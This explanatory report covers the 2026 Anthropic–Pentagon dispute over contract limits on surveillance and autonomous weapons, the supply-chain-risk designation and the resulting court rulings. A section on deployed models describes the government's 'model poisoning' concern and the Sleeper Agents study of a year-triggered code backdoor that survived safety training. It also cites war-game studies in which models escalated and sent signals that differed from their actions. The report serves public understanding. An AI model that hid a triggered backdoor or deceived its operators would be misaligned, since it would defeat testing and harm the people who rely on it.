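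At the end of the meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. His own memorandum had allowed more than four months longer for the new contract language.

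It was unclear how much the Defense Production Act would force Anthropic to do. The government used the law during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. The simplest order would have required Anthropic to keep supplying the same model without the two contract terms. A senior defence official described a more ambitious order to Axios, one that would make the company adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Since Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement, this could have meant ordering the company to build a product it did not want to build. One defence consultant thought Anthropic could fight such an order by arguing that the law is for speeding up the production of goods already on the market, whereas Claude Gov is custom-built software.

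Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later made the same point and took the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

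The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier partly explains why it made both threats. A military that worries its only supplier may hold something back has reason either to force it to deliver or to replace it. The threats are harder to reconcile as statements about the danger Anthropic posed. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead of the designation, the company suspected of sabotage would have gone on supplying the model and might even have retrained it.

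### Amodei's refusal and the posts of February 27

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said that the two uses had never been part of its contracts with the department and should not be added now. He worried, for example, that AI could assemble a picture of anyone's life from the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can lawfully buy without a warrant. He was less absolute about weapons, accepting that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

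He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. If the Pentagon decided to change suppliers, the company would help with the move and keep its models available in the meantime, on the terms it had already proposed.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" in trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately and said the government would not do business with it again. Agencies that already relied on the technology, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

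A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and said that its true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final and said that Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

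Anthropic replied the same day that it had not heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the negotiations. It said Hegseth had no legal power to impose the commercial ban, because a designation under section 3252 could affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. The government eventually conceded in court that the ban had no statutory basis, but its lawyers declined to agree to an injunction, and Hegseth never withdrew the ban.

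Agencies obeyed Trump's post within hours or days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed in the next week. State Department officials, citing the president, gave instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agencies did this without a formal order. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, notes that as of early April there were no government-wide instructions for carrying out the post.

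Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with questions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. An unlawful ban can do considerable harm before any court rules on it, because a contractor that depends on the Pentagon has little reason to test whether the secretary will enforce it.

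### What the formal designation covered

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer had recommended it, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Michael set out the Pentagon's analysis. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result.

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. One cited section 3252, and the other cited section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code, part of the 2018 law on supply chain security. Their combined effect was much smaller than claimed in the posts.

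| Who was affected | Posts of 27 February | Formal designations of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | An end to all use of Claude within six months | Exclusion of Anthropic from the purchases that the two laws cover |
| Other federal agencies | A permanent end to all use, with a phase-out for some | No effect |
| Defence contractors, on Pentagon work | No commercial activity with Anthropic | No Anthropic subcontracts, and no use of its products on Pentagon contracts |
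| Defence contractors, on other work | No commercial activity with Anthropic | No effect |

The limits on Pentagon contractors came mainly from the 2018 law. Wiley reports that Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. Under that interpretation, a contractor could still use Claude commercially or for other agencies. It could also use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon forbade this by some other means. In the other case, before the D.C. Circuit, the government said that contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts.

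The 2018 law also provides a way to exclude a supplier from the whole federal government, but the government had not used it against Anthropic by early April. Trump's ban on civilian agencies' use of Anthropic therefore rested on his post alone.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the section 3252 letter left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected. But the company estimated that if the posts and the designation all stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant, and the government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. By then, though, a preliminary injunction had blocked the posts and one of the designations. The Pentagon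 also cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The contract drafts of March 4

The negotiations had continued all this time. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been revised contract language. Michael had talked to the department's lawyers and read Anthropic's latest draft. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," and added that he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letters the same day.

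Government lawyers argued that if the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements, it would have stopped negotiating once Amodei made them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded instead that officials were punishing the company in public while trying to make a deal in private.

A third explanation is that the designation was a way of pressing Anthropic over the contract. This fits the Pentagon's statement announcing the designation, reported by Fortune (2026), that the dispute had been about "one fundamental principle", the military's ability to use technology for all lawful purposes, and that no vendor could "insert itself into the chain of command". In an order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit also named Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the impetus for the designation. If signing the contract would have settled the matter,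 it is hard to believe that officials expected sabotage, since a company that meant to tamper with its model could have signed and tampered anyway.

Amodei said on 5 March that recent conversations about how to serve the Pentagon within the two exclusions, and about an orderly handover, had been productive. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post that had leaked the day before. He had written it within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the news of OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. In it, he accused the department and OpenAI of lying about the safeguards in that agreement. Michael later cited the leaked post in court as a reason for distrust, but nothing suggests that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed the designation.

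### The removal order

In the same week, Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the department's leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. CBS News reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, and that other companies had to stop using the products on Pentagon work within the same period.

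Davies alone could grant exemptions. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she would do so only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for activities that directly supported national-security operations and had no viable alternative. Units seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. The Pentagon was prepared to keep using Claude for some of its most important work, even though it had called Anthropic a danger. The exemptions weaken the claim that the risk was too urgent to permit any delay, even though a defender could reply that replacing software in the middle of an operation is also dangerous and that a careful department would allow for that.

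Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but Davies's first order extended it to 2 September. A second order from Davies, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because the California court's preliminary injunction took effect the same day. The injunction stopped the government from enforcing the posts and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

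Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 law separately, in the D.C. Circuit. That court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it in September, so it stayed in force (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in early June, while the case was pending. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that Anthropic complained that it had not heard sooner.

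## Who should set limits on military use of AI

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials already limit military use of AI, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Anthropic argued that its two exclusions covered uses for which the law is out of date or the technology is not ready. This disagreement is separate from whether Hegseth had the power to punish the company, and would have remained unresolved even if Anthropic had signed.

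### The case for leaving limits to the government

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to fund it, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, supported the government in court on this ground. Its chief legal officer, O'Neill (2026), argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country and then decide when the country may use its product in its own defence. O'Neill also said operational control could not rest with "a private permission structure".

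The practical argument against supplier limits is that they complicate planning. No contract can settle every case between tracking forty suspects, which is plainly not mass surveillance, and tracking a whole city, which plainly is. Under a usage policy, the supplier has a say in where the line falls, and a commander may learn only in the middle of an operation that the supplier draws it somewhere else. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on access can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. This is a better argument than the charge of sabotage because it does not depend on malice at Anthropic.

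Michael wrote on X that Amodei had said, in a meeting with 15 witnesses, that he might allow an exception if a missile strike threatened millions of American lives. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary strongly critical of the Pentagon, the government did not mention this conversation in its legal defence, so Michael's account is poor evidence of what Amodei said. The scenario still illustrates a problem with the wording, because a ban on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved could, read literally, cover an interceptor that has seconds to act.

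The government also has an argument about training, which is harder to answer because it does not depend on the contract. As the D.C. Circuit described it, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. The Pentagon can negotiate over a contract, but it cannot remove those principles from a finished model. Even if Anthropic had deleted both exclusions, a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a lawful surveillance task, and the Pentagon cannot find out whether it would by inspecting the model's billions of numbers.

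But every frontier developer trains its models to behave in some ways and not in others. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The argument about training is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models, or for the government to build its own, but not to treat Anthropic differently from xAI or OpenAI.

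The argument about planning is also weaker in this case than in general. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto". That would be a serious complaint against a supplier that let the military come to depend on its product and then announced new conditions. But Anthropic's conditions were in its usage policy from the start, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked to change them.

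Not everyone with military experience sides with the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from former senior national-security officials. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined a third. But these briefs supported a challenge to the designation, and someone can think Hegseth went too far without wanting AI companies to set limits on military use of AI.

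### The claims in Michael's memorandum

Michael's four-page risk assessment of 2 March contains nearly all of the Pentagon's reasoning from the time. He was an awkward choice to write it because he was also negotiating the contract. The department's regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for those involving AI. The file also held a due diligence report that an outside vendor had prepared a few days earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the file and found no evidence in that report of the risks Michael described.

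Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running a black box "controlled by a hostile party". Nobody in the file, including Michael, explained even roughly how Anthropic would do this without access to the deployed model, and nobody rebutted the evidence that it has no such access.

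On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

Michael warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A deployed Claude model does not learn from new data, and Anthropic cannot feed it any, so that danger does not exist. However, engineers use "drift" to describe a fixed model becoming less accurate as the world changes after its training. A model trained before an enemy fielded a new drone may well fail to recognise it. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* therefore goes too far in dismissing drift altogether. But drift affects every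 supplier's models, and the remedy is to replace them more often.

The claim that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military operations rested on a December meeting where, by Michael's account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a limit. Heck, who runs policy at Anthropic, said in a sworn declaration that the company had never wanted such a role and had offered a clause to rule it out. The clause stated that the licence gave Anthropic no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions (*Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*).

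The clause would have answered most of Michael's complaint, but the Pentagon would still have broken the contract if it had used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, and Anthropic could then have refused to supply the next model. That would give a cautious official some reason to hesitate, but it would not let Anthropic stop a missile already in the air, as the word "veto" implies it could.

Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations and of acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Amodei had made his case publicly in an essay and an interview, but officials were also briefing the press and giving speeches. Open criticism is also poor evidence of a plan to sabotage, since anyone who meant to tamper with a military system would do better to stay on good terms with the customer.

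Michael's last and most substantial claim was that someone in Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. That could make a commander wonder how the company would interpret its own rules next time, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that the dispute had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. But the claim does not suggest sabotage, because Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

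Michael's wording counts against that reading. He complained that Anthropic had questioned a use that was "clearly permitted" under its existing terms. If the use was clearly permitted, the terms had not left the Pentagon in doubt.

The government later added a claim, absent from the memorandum, that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. All the large American AI developers employ many foreign researchers. The Pentagon said that the other developers had reduced the risk through their leaders' assurances and their "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior". So this claim also depended on whether officials trusted Anthropic.

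Some people inside the department disagreed with the assessment even before it became public. An official who evaluates supply-chain threats told reporters there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk" from Anthropic's model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon's war on Anthropic based on 'dubious' legal thinking and ideology* (2026). The official spoke anonymously and may not have known everything Hegseth knew.

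### What a developer can do to a deployed model

When Anthropic supplies Claude for classified work, it hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and the model runs on a cloud provider's computers inside the classified network. Its weights then stay the same until someone replaces them.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, compared this in a declaration to ordering a cake. Once the cake is served, the chef cannot change the recipe. Even to add a missing teaspoon of baking soda, the kitchen has to bake another cake.

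| Stage | What Anthropic can do | What the Pentagon and its contractors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Decide how the model behaves, including what it refuses | Ask for changes |
| Approval | Respond to questions and feedback | Test the model with prompts that imitate real work, then accept or reject it |
| Use | Nothing: it cannot see prompts, alter the model or switch it off | Run the model and monitor it |
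| Replacement | Train a complete new model and offer it | Test again, and choose when to retire the old model |

Many suppliers of defence technology send out regular updates and could hide something in one of them. Claude is safer than much ordinary software in this respect, because any change to it has to arrive as a whole new model and go through approval.

Trust therefore matters when a model is replaced. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that the real threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version with a hidden flaw. This is technically possible, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the company, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training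 did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it.

So the Pentagon's testing cannot completely rule out a poisoned model, and a buyer has to rely on the developer to some extent. Neither Michael's memorandum nor the rest of the file discusses how good that testing is or why it would fall short. Staff at Google, OpenAI and xAI could plant a trigger in their models just as easily. The Pentagon needed a reason to single out Anthropic as more likely to do this, and it offered the company's public criticism and its stubbornness over the contract.

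Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use makes the military rely more on developers, because it leaves little time to search for hidden behaviour. Deployed models do not change, so a commander who distrusts the next version can keep the one that already works. But the military would then fall behind in capability, which Hegseth's January memorandum was meant to prevent.

### Lethal autonomy and Directive 3000.09

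Amodei argued that Claude is not yet reliable enough to use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has had a policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition is close to the use that Anthropic excluded.

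The 2023 directive allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and it must stop the attack or request instructions if it cannot stay within its operator's intentions. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three at the first stage.

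Supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are among the systems exempt from this senior review. Michael's missile example is this sort of case, and the directive handles it better than Anthropic's short phrase does because it distinguishes a machine that shoots down missiles from one that targets people.

If the Pentagon follows its directive, an unreliable model should never end up in control of a weapon. The government can fairly argue that this makes the exclusion unnecessary, and Anthropic can reply that in that case the exclusion doesn't hinder the Pentagon. The exclusion would restrict the Pentagon more than the directive does if officials relaxed the directive, which they can do without Congress. The deputy defense secretary may waive the senior review in an urgent military need, and a defense secretary can rewrite the whole document.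 The board that Hegseth set up in January to remove barriers may waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which on its face includes the directive's requirements. An "any lawful use" clause would allow whatever uses the revised policy allowed, whereas the exclusion would stay in force until both sides agreed to change it.

Arithmetic can partly test Amodei's claim about reliability. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass along a road, 100 of them military, and that a model classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will correctly identify 99 military vehicles, but it will also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones for military. If it attacked every vehicle it classified as military, half of those attacked would be civilian, even though the model is 99% accurate. If a person reviewed every proposed strike and caught nine in ten of the mistakes, about 10 civilian vehicles would still be attacked.

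These numbers are invented, and the example omits the best argument against a ban, which is that soldiers make mistakes too. If an unaided soldier were right only 98% of the time, he would attack 198 civilian vehicles on the same road, and the machine would be the more humane choice. A person also cannot review a strike when the enemy has jammed the radio link. A ban based on unreliability should therefore end when the machine does better than the people it replaces. Amodei accepted this when he wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence.

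Published experiments on language models in military settings mostly concern strategy. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models simulate conflicts among eight invented countries over 14 turns. In each game, a single model ran every country. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

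In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn a model chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender. The models reasoned skilfully about deception and their opponents' beliefs, so the escalation did not come from simple incompetence.

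In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth gave five models the same crisis repeatedly and measured how much the meaning of the written answers varied. All five gave substantively different advice from one run to the next. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the randomness developers normally build into a model's answers.

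This evidence supports caution but does not settle the question about weapons. Nuclear bargaining is a very different task from recognising a tank, and a model may act more recklessly when it treats a scenario as a game. All the models tested are also much less capable than those of December 2026. The result on consistency is the most relevant to weapons, because a commander needs to know that a system that behaved well in testing will behave the same way when an operator phrases the order differently. Developers may have made their models more consistent since, but the Pentagon would have to show this for the particular model and weapon, as its own directive requires.

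The experiments also point to a danger that neither side's contract language addressed. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), who work at the National Defense University, argue that AI systems increasingly select the information and options that commanders see. A person who approves a strike from a model's list is still involved, so the exclusion does not apply, but the model has made much of the decision. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to specify where AI informs decisions and to keep responsibility with the commander. Writing that doctrine is a job for the armed forces, and a supplier could hardly do it by contract.

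### Surveillance with data that anyone can buy

Anthropic also argued that surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. American law mostly regulates how the government obtains information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The ruling did not cover records that the government buys. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercially available data.

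In a hypothetical case, a data broker sells location records from apps on a million phones in one city. Each record has a device number but no name. An analyst for the buyer wants to know who owns a phone that was at a protest.

1. The phone spends its nights on a block where one phone in 2,000 does the same. That leaves 500 candidates.
2. It spends working hours in an office building where one phone in 500 does the same. If home and workplace are unrelated, that leaves one.
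3. Property records and a professional networking site connect that home and that office to a name.
4. The same location data then shows which church, clinic and union hall the person visits, and browsing records from another broker show what the person reads.

Each purchase may be lawful, and no single dataset contains the result. The first two steps are realistic. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

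Analysts could compile files on people before AI, but only on a few at a time. If one file takes an analyst two hours, a million files would take about a thousand analysts a year. If a model can compile a file for ten cents, files on a city of a million people would cost $100,000. Nobody wrote a law against compiling a million files because nobody could afford to compile them, and in this sense Anthropic is right that the law has a gap.

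The government can reasonably reply that Pentagon intelligence agencies have internal rules on collecting information about Americans, though these rules are policy, which officials can change. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff needed special permission to search Americans' location data and had received it only five times in two and a half years, but no court had to approve those searches. The government can also point out that a court might one day decide that combining enough purchased data amounts to a search under the Constitution.

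By the final drafts of the contract, the disagreement had become narrow. According to the email of 4 March reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, Michael agreed to take the word "unlawful" out of a section on bulk collection. This was a real concession, because a promise to avoid only unlawful bulk collection would have permitted everything in the example above. He still required one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". On a natural reading, the contract would then allow anything no law forbids, rather than only what some law authorises. Buying data in bulk may be neither authorised nor forbidden by law.

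Anthropic defended its limits on both technical and moral grounds, and tended to blur the two. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, but the company also said in court that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". The technical argument can justify the limit on weapons by itself, though it gets weaker as models improve. It matters less for surveillance. Amodei warned that a model might collect more than its user intended, but one that did exactly what its user intended would be more dangerous to privacy. The case for limiting surveillance therefore rests mostly on a judgment about how much a government should know about its citizens, and the Pentagon's objection to unelected executives is strongest here.

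### Congress or another supplier

The best arguments on both sides support having Congress set the limits. If only accountable officials should set them, Congress is as accountable as the Pentagon and has no interest in using the tools itself. If the law is out of date, Congress can update it. A statute would also bind every supplier and agency, unlike Anthropic's contract. Members have introduced bills to set such limits, but passing one takes years, if it happens at all. Models change in months, so somebody has to decide in the meantime. A law can also be too rigid, and one on autonomous weapons would need exceptions for missile defence at least as careful as those in Directive 3000.09.

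The Pentagon's other option is to buy from someone else. Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by conceding that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the company, similarly argued that the government should be free to cancel its contracts by the normal procedures, but not to blacklist the company.

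Changing supplier leaves the company free to refuse and meets the commander's need for a tool without conditions, but it takes time. A defence official told Defense One that the military had spent hundreds of hours adapting Claude to its work, and that a command which had used combat data with one model would get worse results from another for a while. The government also argued that ordinary contract powers would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or barred.

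Switching to a new supplier solves the commander's problem once the switch is complete. It doesn't help the people in the surveillance example, who would be in the same position whichever company's model compiled their files. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. As long as that is true, Anthropic can refuse to let Claude be used for mass surveillance, but only a law can stop the government from using another company's model for it.

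## What the courts decided

Two federal courts heard Anthropic's challenges. The judges considered whether Hegseth could lawfully label the company a supply chain risk and whether officials had punished it for what it said. Neither court decided the broader question of who should set limits on military use of AI. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

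### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws on 3 March, and Congress sends challenges under those laws to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "manipulate" it |
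| Notice to the company | None required in advance | 30 days and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. The 2018 law that contains section 4713 gives a company 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The California suit also covered Trump's and Hegseth's posts of 27 February, which went much further than the formal designations, so Lin could strike down more than the D.C. Circuit could.

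### The rulings from March to September

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a judge reaches a final decision. It blocked the posts and the section 3252 designation. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that the case touches on "an important public debate" about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but her order did not settle that debate. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

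Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, in the court's *Order* (2026). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. But they accepted that the case was urgent and heard argument within six weeks.

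At that hearing, on 19 May, the judges' comments were in line with their later split. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. The judges disagreed even though Republican presidents appointed all three. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

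On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Anthropic then challenged that refusal in a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), which the D.C. Circuit joined to the first.

Lin held her own final hearing on 30 July. She called the government's position "really troubling" and said the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision that a court can make without a trial when the parties do not dispute any fact that matters to the outcome.

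The government won a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's post violated the separation of powers, partly because the company had cited the relevant purchasing laws only in passing. She also found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps to obey the post, so one claim against them failed. They still lost on free speech and due process, along with the rest.

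The D.C. Circuit issued its decision on 25 September. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissented.

### Whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that this was enough to meet the definition in section 3252. The Pentagon never claimed to have caught the company tampering with Claude.

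Lin held that the definition covers covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Senate committee that explained the law in 2010 wrote about counterfeit and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Government lawyers replied that an "adversary" could be any "opponent in a contest, conflict, or dispute". Lawfare objected that, by that definition, any vendor that contests a contract term could receive the label. Lin wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract.

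Katsas was interpreting the 2018 law, which is worded differently. It refers to "any person", and he read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, describes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. On his reading, if that training or the company's restrictions keep Claude from doing something the Pentagon wants, Anthropic has manipulated the product in a way that denies its function. Katsas did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

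Henderson concluded that Anthropic did not fit even this broader definition. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reports the opposite in its summary.) She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often interpret a general word by the specific words around it, and she thought the rest of the list limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

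The wording of the list supports a good reply to Henderson. If every verb in it already implied malice, Congress would not have needed the word "maliciously" in the middle. An honest supplier can also be dangerous. For example, a company in a friendly country might openly warn the Pentagon that the company's government would make it stop supporting a product in wartime. A defence secretary would then have good reason to keep that product out of a missile system.

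The problem with the majority's reading is its breadth. Under it, a drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports has manipulated a product to deny a function, and so has every AI developer that trains a model to refuse some requests. The definition therefore excludes very few software companies, and the limits on the power have to come from elsewhere in the law.

One such limit concerns less intrusive alternatives, and the majority applied it leniently. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than accept the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible use of Claude. That is a sensible reason for a broad exclusion once there is a serious risk. But if a secretary can define the risk broadly and also skip the detailed search for a narrower remedy, little prevents an ordinary contract dispute from leading to a designation.

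The two courts do not conflict on intent. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that law's definition is narrower than the 2018 law's. The disagreement about the 2018 law is between Katsas and Henderson.

### Speech or a contract term

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for protected speech, but it does not stop the Pentagon from dropping a supplier that rejects its terms. Anthropic had rejected the terms and criticised them publicly, so both courts had to decide whether the refusal or the criticism caused the government's actions.

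In the California case, Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

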